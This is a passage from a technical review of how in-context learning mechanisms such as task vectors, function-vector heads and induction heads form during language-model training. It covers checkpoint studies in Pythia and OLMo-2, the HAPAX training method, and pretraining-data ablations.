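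Dong and colleagues conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single example, which would limit the tasks it can represent. Suppose a task swaps the two entries of its input, and the prompt shows $(1,0) \to (0,1)$ and $(0,1) \to (1,0)$. The two examples add up to $(1,1) \to (1,1)$. A gradient step on this combined example, with a learning rate of one, predicts $(1,1)$ for the query $(1,0)$, which mixes the right and wrong answers. They report that language models fail on tasks of this kind when given inserted vectors. So the extraction test can miss an ability that the model has when it sees all the examples.

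Yang and colleagues also tried to produce stronger task vectors by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\underbrace{\ell\bigl(M(P),\, y\bigr)}_{\text{prediction from examples}} + \underbrace{\ell\bigl(M(x_{\text{test}};\,\tau),\, y_{\text{test}}\bigr)}_{\text{prediction from the inserted vector}} .$$

Here $M$ is the model, $P$ a prompt with examples, and $\tau$ an activation from a layer the researchers choose. With this term, eight-layer models performed about as well with the vector as with the examples, provided the vector came from a middle or late layer. Performance with examples stayed about the same on ordinary prompts and improved on some unusual ones, such as prompts in which the task changes partway through.

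The ordinary eight-layer model had learned the task without this vector, so the ability does not require one. The added term rewards a portable vector directly, whereas ordinary training rewards it only if it helps predict the next answer. These comparisons identify conditions that favour a task vector, but they don't show the order in which its parts form.

### How diverse data change the representation

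The flip rates in Li and Webb's experiments depended heavily on the training data. In one series, they restricted some tokens to role A and others to role B during training. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, all the models were accurate on sequences that kept these roles. But the flip rate fell from 98 percent with no tokens restricted to nearly zero with all tokens restricted. The fully restricted model also failed on sequences with the roles swapped. A larger vocabulary prevented this failure.

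The flip rate was also higher with more rules. With 100 tokens, it was 5 percent for two rules and 95 percent for ten when accuracy converged. The ten rules used patterns of five tokens instead of three, so the number of rules was not the only difference.

Architecture mattered much less. Even an MLP without attention reached a flip rate of 100 percent, so a high flip rate does not show that a model has symbol abstraction heads. Li and Webb's transformers also lacked the "symbolic induction heads" and "retrieval heads" that language models use to apply the pattern to new words. Instead, the transformers' later layers gradually rotated the representation until the right word could be read from it. The results explain what favours an abstract representation but cover only part of the mechanism in language models.

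Diversity also affects how a model handles tasks it has never seen. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on rolls of biased dice, Markov chains and linear regression. They defined the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average activation on long sequences from task $k$ minus the average over all tasks. With three training tasks, the activation $h_t$ at position $t$ was approximately

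$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token, and the three coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ are nonnegative and add up to one. The coefficients closely followed the Bayesian probabilities of the three tasks. As a sequence from task 1 got longer, the activation moved from the middle of a triangle towards the corner for task 1.

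A point in this triangle can only represent a mixture of known tasks. To study new tasks, Yan and colleagues gave three main tasks 90 percent of the training data and divided the rest among a varying number of minor tasks. At the start of training, activations on new tasks lay mostly in the same plane as the main task vectors. Much of this overlap remained when there were few minor tasks, but when there were many, the activations gradually moved into a nearly perpendicular subspace as the model got better at new tasks.

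Small overlap would mean little on its own, because a random direction in 128 dimensions has on average only 1.6 percent of its squared length in a given plane. Yan and colleagues therefore removed each subspace and measured how much of the improvement from context the model lost:

| Data | Removed subspace | Loss on main tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
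| Dice | Perpendicular | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Perpendicular | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Perpendicular | 3% | 85% |

Removing random perpendicular directions reduced performance on new tasks by only 2 to 3 percent. This shows that familiar and new tasks depend on different parts of the activation, but it doesn't show which heads produce those parts. It also means that a test built around the vectors of familiar tasks can miss the representation a model uses for new ones.

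Yan and colleagues attribute the change to having less data per minor task, because the change disappeared over the range they could test when they held that amount fixed. This is hard to reconcile with Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above their threshold, more sequences per task did not bring memorizing back. The results may differ because of the task mixture, since Raventós and colleagues used all their training tasks equally often.

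### Comparison with induction heads

Induction heads usually form in one abrupt change. Minegishi and colleagues also saw a single jump when they reduced their set-up to one task, but with several tasks the model formed a sequence of circuits. When each item has several possible answers, the model can find intermediate solutions that reduce the error before it can reliably identify the task. Han and colleagues' types created similar steps, although in one run the steps occurred together.

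In Minegishi and colleagues' main experiment, the first layer of the final circuit acts as a previous-token head, but it took on this role only in the last phase, so a copying circuit did not come first. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov chains, attention to the previous state grew before the general circuit was complete because it helped a little on its own. In Minegishi and colleagues' task, the model can reduce the loss earlier by memorizing labels and using the set of labels in the prompt. The order seems to depend on what reduces the loss at each point in training, which varies by task.

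This doesn't show whether language models need to learn copying before they can form task vectors. Minegishi and colleagues excluded the query's item from the examples, so their model couldn't improve its predictions by finding a matching item and copying its label. Text is full of repeated names and phrases, so copying helps a language model's predictions early in training. The attention heads that learn to copy could then become part of a circuit for other tasks, even if a small model can form that circuit without them.

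### Tasks in ordinary text

Small models may also form task vectors for reasons that don't apply to ordinary text. In most of these experiments, one hidden task governs the whole prompt, the tasks follow a simple distribution, and the loss counts only the answers, so the context is useful mainly for identifying the task. Ordinary documents rarely consist of input-answer pairs. Their topic, style and purpose can change, and a language model has to predict every token, including many for which no single task description would help.

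Real tasks also overlap. When Han and colleagues let some types of regression share input entries, the model separated two unrelated groups of types but not the types within each group. Yan and colleagues found a clearer limit when they hid sequences of nested brackets among random tokens. Predicting the next bracket depends on the whole history of open brackets, and the activations did not settle into a stable vector for each task.

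Han and colleagues also tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, on 12 tasks involving parts of speech or operations on binary numbers. To gauge how well the model's activations separated by task, they measured how often an activation's ten nearest neighbours came mostly from the same task. This score and the accuracy with four examples rose together, but more gradually than in the small model. The shared timing doesn't show that better separation caused the higher accuracy. Averaging over tasks could also hide abrupt changes, since the average would rise gradually even if the model learned each task suddenly but at a different time.

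## Function vectors across the checkpoints of language models

In small transformers, a task representation can form at the same time as an ability or long after it. To find out when one forms in a language model, researchers need a measurement that they can repeat at every checkpoint and that identifies particular parts of the network. The usual measurement scores each attention head by how much its output alone helps the model perform the task.

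### Scoring a head on one task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced this procedure. Take antonyms, with prompts such as *hot: cold, tall: short, wet: dry, open:*, where the answer is *closed*. For each head $a$, there are three steps:

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts with different words, and average the head's output at the last token. This gives $\bar a^t$ for task $t$.
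2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, as in *hot: short, tall: dry, wet: cold, open:*, and record the probability of *closed*.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with this one head's output replaced by $\bar a^t$, and record the probability again.

The change in probability is the head's causal indirect effect,

$$\text{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$. If the probability of *closed* rises from 0.04 to 0.10, the effect is 0.06. Averaging over many prompts and tasks gives the head's FV score. The heads with the highest scores are the function vector (FV) heads, and the function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs,

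$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t ,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of FV heads. Todd and colleagues add this vector to the residual stream on another prompt and check whether the model performs the task.

The averaging in step 1 helps separate FV heads from copying heads. An ordinary induction head copies a token that differs from prompt to prompt, so its average output should do little to raise the probability of *closed*. A high score shows that a head's average output can partly make up for useless examples, but an ablation is needed to show that the model relies on the head when the examples are intact.

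### Disabling the two kinds of heads

Yin and Steinhardt gave each attention head in 12 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, a function vector (FV) score and an induction score. Seven of the models came from Pythia, a family with public checkpoints. The induction score measures prefix matching on repeated random tokens, much like the test Olsson and colleagues used. They counted the top 2 percent of heads by FV score as FV heads and the top 2 percent by induction score as induction heads.

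In seven models, the function vector (FV) heads and the induction heads had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. But the FV and induction scores are correlated. In most models, the FV heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated 1 to 20 percent of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Ablating FV heads lowered accuracy the most, though ablating induction heads also lowered it more than ablating random ones. They then repeated the test, leaving out of each group any heads that ranked in the top 2 percent on the other group's score. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as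 ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining FV heads still lowered it a great deal. Earlier studies that credited induction heads with few-shot learning may have been measuring heads that were also FV heads.

The two kinds of heads had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened with model size. The result was reversed for the token-loss difference in models with 345 million parameters or more, where disabling induction heads had a larger effect than disabling FV heads, though this gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, disabling either kind had no more effect than disabling random heads.

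The comparison is somewhat uneven because the FV score selects heads that raise the probability of right answers in few-shot prompts, while the induction score selects heads with a particular attention pattern on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt computed the FV scores on separate tasks, which prevents the most direct circularity, but it is still not very surprising that FV heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. Larger models lose very little accuracy without their other induction heads, which is a more informative result.

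### Eight checkpoints of Pythia

Yin and Steinhardt then computed both scores at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. FV scores began to rise around step 16,000 and grew gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared, well before the FV scores rose.

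FV heads therefore probably did not cause the first gains in accuracy. Copying may explain some of those gains, since 13 of the study's 45 tasks are extractive. However, the FV score could rise later than the representation it is meant to detect appears. The score measures a change in the probability of the final answer, so it depends on whether later layers can turn the head's output into *closed*. A head that encoded the task at step 5,000 would score near zero if those layers could not yet use the encoding. One could check this by giving early checkpoints the later layers of the finished model, as Singh and colleagues did in their study of transience.

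Early in training, many individual heads that ended up with high FV scores had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

The timing partly explains this one-way pattern. Hardly any head had a substantial FV score before step 16,000, so a head could only have changed from an FV head to an induction head late in training, long after most induction heads had formed. The plots also show only the heads that ranked highest on one of the two scores. If many other heads had high induction scores early on but later became neither type, having once been an induction head would be less specific to FV heads than it seems.

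The induction score also measures only where a head attends, not whether it copies. Some early heads in Pythia may have attended like induction heads without ever copying well, like the translation head that Olsson and colleagues examined.

### Two explanations for the change

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, and that training replaces the simpler mechanism once the more effective one develops. Consistent with this, induction heads form first, and FV heads sit in slightly deeper layers, where they can build on more processing. Larger models also lose little few-shot accuracy without their pure induction heads, as expected if FV heads had replaced them. But this conjecture doesn't explain why some FV heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint.

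These exceptions may be partly due to the test. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. During training, these heads learn to attend to the ends of multi-token words, and they are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. The standard induction score is measured on sequences of random tokens, which contain few real words, so it could miss these heads. It is unknown whether any of them become FV heads.

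The second conjecture is that an FV head combines induction with another mechanism. Its induction score would then fall because its attention serves several purposes, even though it can still do induction. This would explain why induction scores and FV scores are correlated. The main evidence against this conjecture is that disabling FV heads without high induction scores still greatly reduces accuracy, so a head doesn't seem to need both functions to be useful.

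Even if the first conjecture is right about how these heads developed, FV heads may not need induction to form. Training may reuse heads that already attend to relevant places in the prompt simply because they are available, and might build FV heads from other heads if they were not. We can't tell from the data, which cover eight checkpoints from one family of models with no intervention on training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training, and experiments that suppress copying during pretraining come close to that test.

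### Label retrieval in OLMo-2

A more detailed history requires a circuit whose parts researchers can test separately. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes one in three fully trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts list short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as *foo* after praise and *bar* after complaints, and end with a new sentence. The correct label is in the prompt, but matching tokens isn't enough to find it because the new sentence doesn't appear earlier.

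Heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, here praise or complaint, into the residual stream at the label that follows it. In the upper layers, about 90 "reader" heads compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching label. Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match a class instead of a token. In Qwen3-4B, disabling 20 readers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.74 nats, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

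Gao and Gao changed the prompt in two ways to separate the stored class from the label itself. Swapping the labels throughout affected the answer mainly through the readers' values at the label tokens, while replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class affected it mainly through the keys. Replacing the sentence with another from the *same* class hardly changed the answer. They found no step that resembled gradient descent, although they studied only this kind of labelling.

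The circuit also has a gate, a direction in the residual stream that depends on whether any label occurs more than once. If no label repeats, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, and Qwen3-4B outputs one of the labels on only 10 percent of prompts. The gate's signal comes partly from heads that attend from a label to its earlier copies, a matching step that some induction circuits also use.

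To see in what order these abilities develop, Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B, with 30 prompts of each kind:

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
| Usually gives no label if none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion |
| Favours the right label over the wrong one if none repeats | Never | By 630 billion |

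In the last row, the model's top prediction may still be some other word. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit forms in a fixed order, from copying to withholding a label to matching by class, but neither model shows the complete sequence. The 7B model had the first two abilities at its earliest checkpoint, and the 1B model never acquired the third. The evidence for the third is also weak, since the 7B model got only about 20 of the 30 prompts right when it first favoured the correct labels.

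Most of these measurements concern behaviour, so they don't show when the individual writers and readers formed. The exception is the group of 16 heads that detect repeated labels. In the 1B model after 10,000 training steps, disabling them changed the right label's advantage from 0.11 to −1.96 nats, so the model already depended on them for copying. Their effect can also change during training. On prompts without a repeated label, disabling them made the 7B model give a label more often early in training but less often once training had finished.

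Gao and Gao also tested Pythia-1.4B, but it performed at chance at all six checkpoints, so this sequence can't be matched to the training steps at which induction and FV scores rise in Pythia.

### Growing the circuit in a small transformer

Gao and Gao also trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters on a synthetic version of the task. Each of its 48 words belonged to two of eight hidden classes, and each sentence consisted of three words with exactly one class in common. They drew new labels for every prompt, so the model couldn't memorize them. It learned the task abruptly, between steps 8,000 and 30,000, and developed class information at the label tokens and one or two reader heads.

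The model did not develop a gate, whether the training data mixed prompts with and without repeated labels or always repeated them. In both cases, looking up the label always gave the right answer, so suppressing the lookup would not have improved the model's predictions. Gao and Gao then changed the data so that the answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned this version, and all four developed a gate. The right label's advantage had been 9 to 11 nats for both kinds of prompt, and was now about 9 with repeated labels and 2 without them.

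Adding or subtracting the gate direction confirmed that the answer depended on it. When a prompt had repeated labels, pushing the activations towards "no repeats" cut the advantage from about 9 nats to 0.7 in one run and 1.1 in another. Random changes of the same size left it at 7.0 and 5.8. In models trained on the earlier data, the push towards "no repeats" had almost no effect.

This is better evidence about the gate's origin than the OLMo-2 checkpoints, because Gao and Gao changed the supposed cause themselves. It shows that a penalty for looking up labels at the wrong time can produce a gate. Ordinary text may impose a similar penalty, since most of it contains no labelled examples, but they have not tested this by changing a language model's pretraining data. They also looked for the parts only in the finished small models, so we don't know in what order the class information, readers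 and gate formed.

### Learning curves of related tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the order in which models learn tasks, using more checkpoints, about 20 per model. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. One combination turns a verb into its *-ing* form and then puts it in capitals, so *run* becomes *RUNNING*. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

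Copying came first in every family, and the rank correlation between two models' task orders averaged 0.81. The agreement was much weaker with a threshold set relative to each model's best accuracy on the task. Combined tasks usually came no earlier than their parts, but in 22 of 76 cases the combination passed the threshold before at least one part. A model therefore does not always need to be accurate on the simple tasks before it is accurate on the combined one, though passing a threshold is only a rough sign that a mechanism exists.

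They then used function vectors to predict the learning curves of combined tasks. For a held-out task $c$, the predicted accuracy at checkpoint $t$ is

$$\hat a_c(t) = k_c^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t .$$

Here $y_t$ lists the other tasks' accuracies at that checkpoint, $K$ contains the similarities between their function vectors, and $k_c$ contains the similarities between those vectors and the held-out task's vector. The prediction is a weighted combination of the other tasks' curves, with larger weights for similar tasks. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small.

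The average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. This $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it tends to be high whenever both curves rise during training, and it doesn't measure errors in their overall level. For OLMo-2 13B, predicting from simple tasks alone instead of all tasks raised $R^2$ slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but also raised the average error in accuracy from 10 to 24 percentage points.

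The result suggests that tasks with similar representations tend to develop together. It doesn't show when the representations formed, because each task has one function vector and the weights are the same at every checkpoint. It also doesn't show that a shared representation causes tasks to develop together, since similar tasks may depend on similar training text.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

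The term "function vector" covers several measurements. Todd and colleagues average over a whole task, while *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes a separate vector for each prompt. Liu and colleagues use either selected heads or the whole hidden state, whichever works better for each model. Two other studies cast doubt on what it means for a head to carry a task.

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), Wang examined three Pythia models on prompts that labeled pairs of digits A or B by a hidden rule, such as A if the digits add up to more than 7. Some candidate function-vector heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the right label, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule. The models were only 55 to 61 percent accurate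 beforehand, so these heads may behave differently in a model that has mastered its task.

A group of heads can look unimportant when its members have opposing effects. In the 410-million-parameter model on one type of rule, disabling the writers lowered the right label's advantage by 0.25 nats, and disabling the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Disabling both had almost no effect. The roles also depend on the task. When Wang disabled the same cancellers on antonym prompts, the right answer's score fell by 1.56 nats, so on that task they supported the right answer.

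This matters for the FV score because the score averages positive and negative effects over many tasks. A head that helps with antonyms but hurts on other tasks can score near zero. If its score rises during training, the head may have started to help on some tasks or stopped hurting on others. However, Wang chose the candidates by how strongly their direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels, not by FV score. Wang also did not test how far the candidates overlap with standard FV heads.

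Opposing heads may be useful. Gao and Gao found 24 "brake" heads that work against the most recent label. Disabling them nearly tripled the correct label's average advantage, but it also made the model favour whichever label came last. To find out how brakes develop, they finetuned Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on prompts with many examples, where a preference for the last label should hurt performance. The brakes did not get stronger, so their origin is still unexplained.

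### Vectors that depend on the prompt format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, across prompt formats. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, a relation's vector from open-ended prompts was nearly orthogonal to its vector from multiple-choice prompts. Within a format, vectors for different relations could be very similar.

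The prompt format also affected the answers. For the word *salty*, inserting an antonym vector from English open-ended prompts into Llama 3.1 70B raised the probability of *sweet* by 56 percentage points. A vector from French prompts mainly made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. A function vector therefore contains information about the prompt format as well as the relation between inputs and answers.

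Heads selected because they represent a relation the same way across formats were almost entirely different from the FV heads. Vectors built from the selected heads had weaker effects than those built from FV heads, but worked more consistently when the format changed. Researchers who track only FV scores could therefore miss the formation of a more abstract representation of the task.

Which heads count as FV heads seems to depend less on format. Opiełka and colleagues found the same FV heads as before when they inserted activations from one format into another. The heads that Yin and Steinhardt followed may therefore also matter for prompts with other layouts, although nobody has shown this for the early checkpoints. Format is more likely to affect the similarities that Liu and colleagues used, because some of their tasks are short word pairs and others are questions about a passage. Two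 tasks could have similar vectors and similar learning curves partly because their prompts look alike.

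## Changing the pretraining of language models to test what in-context learning depends on

In the Pythia models, induction heads appear long before function vector (FV) scores start to rise. This order could mean that FV heads grow out of induction heads, or that the two are unrelated and copying is just easier to learn because text is full of repeated phrases. More checkpoints would date the changes more precisely, but they couldn't separate these explanations, because copying forms in every ordinary run. Researchers have to train a model in which copying is weak or absent and see whether in-context learning beyond copying still appears.

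### Failed attempts to prevent copying

Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried something similar before settling on another method. They penalized the attention pattern of induction heads. When they measured this pattern on random sequences, the models avoided it only on those sequences and kept copying ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text, the pattern weakened, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences, using heads that read the information from a position one token away from the usual one.

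The researchers also reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced about three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as ordinary training did. When they also reset the optimizer's stored state for these heads, training stalled. Gradient descent seems to produce copying in another way as long as copying reduces the loss.

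### Leaving repeats out of the loss

Şahin and colleagues therefore changed which tokens count towards the loss. They named their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The text itself stays the same, and the model can attend to all of it. But a token doesn't count if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context window. The omitted positions are

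$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j)\ \text{for some } i < j\,\}.$$

In *the red fox saw the red hen*, the second *red* doesn't count, because *the red* has occurred before. The second *the* counts, because *saw the* is a new pair that an induction head could not have predicted. *Hen* also counts, and an induction head would have wrongly predicted *fox*.

At every position that still counts toward the loss, the correct next token is one that has not yet followed the current token in the text. Copying is always wrong at these positions, so HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. In line with this, the HAPAX model got worse at repeating natural text as training went on.

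The main experiment compared two models with 1 billion parameters, one trained normally and one with HAPAX, both with Pythia's settings. Each model trained for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX left 31.7 percent out of the loss. To test copying, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and asked it to predict the 25th. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's in relative terms. It also did much worse on most extractive tasks. For example, it named the first of three listed words 19 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary model.

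A model might copy less simply because it learns from fewer tokens. To test this, the researchers trained a control model with the same number of omitted positions in each context, chosen at random. At step 5,000, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the HAPAX model. The difference must therefore come from which positions were omitted. But the control run stopped at step 5,000, so we don't know how random omission would have affected other abilities by the end of training.

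### Abstractive tasks without the jump in copying

The researchers tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples, where a model can copy it. They therefore repeated the test with examples that had a different answer from the query. The table gives accuracy in percent:

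| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

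On average, the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary model on standard prompts and better when the right answer was excluded from the examples. The second result probably overstates its ability, because HAPAX trains a model against predicting a token that has already followed the current one. The answers in a few-shot prompt usually follow the same separator, such as a colon, so this training steers the model away from answers already in the examples, which helps when the right answer is never among them. On sentiment classification, removing the right answer from the examples raised the HAPAX model's accuracy from 17.4 to 36.8 percent and lowered the ordinary model's from 64.6 to 2.7 percent. If there are only two labels, a model can get every such prompt right by choosing the one missing from the examples.

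The tasks on word forms and translation are better evidence, because excluding the answer hardly changes the scores. The HAPAX model correctly formed the past tense of 78 percent of verbs, compared with 55 percent for the ordinary model, and 77 percent of plurals, compared with 64 percent. This shows that the underlying ability survives when copying is much weaker. It doesn't prove that HAPAX improves the ability, because some of the ordinary model's errors may still be wrongly copied answers. The range of abilities is also narrow. On antonyms, the HAPAX model was right 2.2 percent of the time and the ordinary model 0.7 percent.

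With the answer excluded, the two models began to improve at about the same time. In two more pairs of runs with different random seeds, all the models stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000, and then the ordinary and HAPAX models improved together. The token-loss difference of the ordinary models had already peaked at step 1,600, so in an ordinary run copying develops before abstractive ability. The HAPAX models improved on abstractive tasks at about the same time as the ordinary models but without the jump in copying, which suggests that copying is not a prerequisite.

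### The stricter variant and the larger model

The exact rule misses near-repeats. A tokenizer may treat "National" with and without a leading space as different tokens, even though the model represents them almost identically. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter version that also omits a token when its pair is similar to an earlier one, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 between the corresponding token embeddings. This removed 52.5 percent of the tokens from the loss and lowered repetition accuracy by 89 percent relative to the ordinary model.

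The stricter model averaged 10.9 percent on standard abstractive prompts and 12.8 percent with the answer excluded, compared with 20.6 and 15.1 percent for the ordinary model. Only translation improved on average, from 4.3 to 7.9 percent. The decline elsewhere could mean that these tasks need more copying than the milder version suggests, or it could come from losing over half of the training signal, including tokens that teach other things. The random control omitted only 31.7 percent, too little to tell which explanation is right.

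The main result also held for a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens. The HAPAX model averaged 25.2 percent on standard prompts, compared with 23.0 percent for the ordinary model. With the answer excluded, the averages were 30.3 and 18.4 percent. The HAPAX model's sentiment score rose from 28.8 to 86.7 percent when the answer was excluded, so a learned tendency to avoid repeats probably contributes to the larger gap as well.

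### A token-loss difference without copying

Olsson and colleagues used a jump in the token-loss difference to date the appearance of in-context learning. This jump does not occur under HAPAX, and the HAPAX model's score on this measure gets worse over the whole run. Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's jump then disappeared, and its curve was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's.

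The ordinary model's result is more informative because its weights are the same in both calculations. The jump seems to come mainly from positions where copying works. The HAPAX model trains only on tokens that copying can't predict, and the revised measure tests the same kind of tokens, which partly explains the model's lower loss on them.

### The matching heads that remain

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and its score rose over about 1,800 steps. In runs with other seeds, the ordinary models had 8 and 9 such heads and the HAPAX models had 1 and 2.

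Many of the remaining heads find the token that an induction head would promote, but don't copy it. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered that token's probability, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. The training rule may explain this, because under HAPAX any token that has already followed the current one is a wrong answer wherever the loss counts. A head that finds this token and suppresses it therefore reduces the loss. HAPAX may thus still reward the matching part of induction while discouraging the copying part.

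Şahin and colleagues propose another source for these heads. Models may learn to attend to the previous token for other reasons, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads may then match prefixes without being trained to. To test this, they took the output of an early layer from step 5,000 of the ordinary run, when the layer already contained previous-token heads, and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most strongly later ranked among the ordinary model's strongest prefix-matching heads, and two of the HAPAX model's top three also responded. The starting weights seem to favour certain heads, but 0.122 is far below the score of a working induction head.

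### What this means for the precursor conjecture

FV heads still formed under HAPAX, and disabling them reduced abstractive accuracy more than disabling prefix-matching heads did. This is evidence against the conjecture that FV heads develop from induction heads, at least if that requires many strong induction heads or their sudden appearance. Yin and Steinhardt offered the conjecture as speculation and suggested that induction makes FV heads easier to learn, not that it is necessary. But even then, we would expect abstractive ability to be delayed under HAPAX, and it was not.

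The conjecture could still be right. Copying persisted at a lower level, and a few weak induction heads might be enough to start the process. A head that matches prefixes but suppresses the token might also become an FV head, since it already attends to relevant places in the prompt. Ruling this out would require tracing the FV heads of a HAPAX model back through training and checking that their prefix-matching scores had always been low. Şahin and colleagues compare head scores between trained models, which doesn't show how individual FV heads developed.

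The length of training also limits the test. The main HAPAX run stopped at step 19,900, and FV scores in Pythia only began to rise around step 16,000, so the experiment covers the early growth of abstractive ability but little of the period when induction scores fell and FV scores rose.

HAPAX may also produce the same ability through a different mechanism. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but reduced the HAPAX model's accuracy less. The ordinary model may therefore use part of the copying circuit for abstractive tasks, while the HAPAX model spreads the computation across more components. The ability can form without the abrupt transition, but the transition may still contribute when it occurs.

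The main results come from one seed per training method. Runs with other seeds show the same general pattern, although they used a different number format and different hardware. The evidence is fairly strong that models don't need the sudden formation of induction heads to do simple abstractive tasks, but it is much weaker on whether a model could do without induction altogether.

### Corrupting parallel phrases

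If exact repeats aren't necessary, models must learn to use examples from something else in ordinary text. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to do this from phrases that follow a similar template. One article in their data contains the phrase "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013". A model that picks up the pattern is more likely to predict a year at the end of the later phrase, even though the year is different.

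To find such pairs, they gave GPT-2 one gradient step on the last token of the earlier phrase and measured how much this helped with the last token of the later one:

$$\alpha = \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the later phrase's last token before and after the step, given only a short stretch of preceding text. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15, $\alpha$ is about 0.41. To save computation, they updated the model on batches of 128 earlier phrases, so the method identifies a stretch of text that helps, not the exact matching phrase.

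They then replaced the last token of the highest-scoring later phrases with random tokens and continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. Their nine test tasks included verb forms, synonyms and copying, with 64 to 128 examples per prompt. The table gives the average accuracy in percentage points above guessing for two of the models:

| Training text | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
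|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 34.8 | 38.6 |
| Random positions corrupted | 34.9 | 42.6 |
| Parallel phrases corrupted | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| Parallel phrases corrupted, exact repeats kept | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| Other long-range dependencies corrupted | 28.1 | 37.6 |

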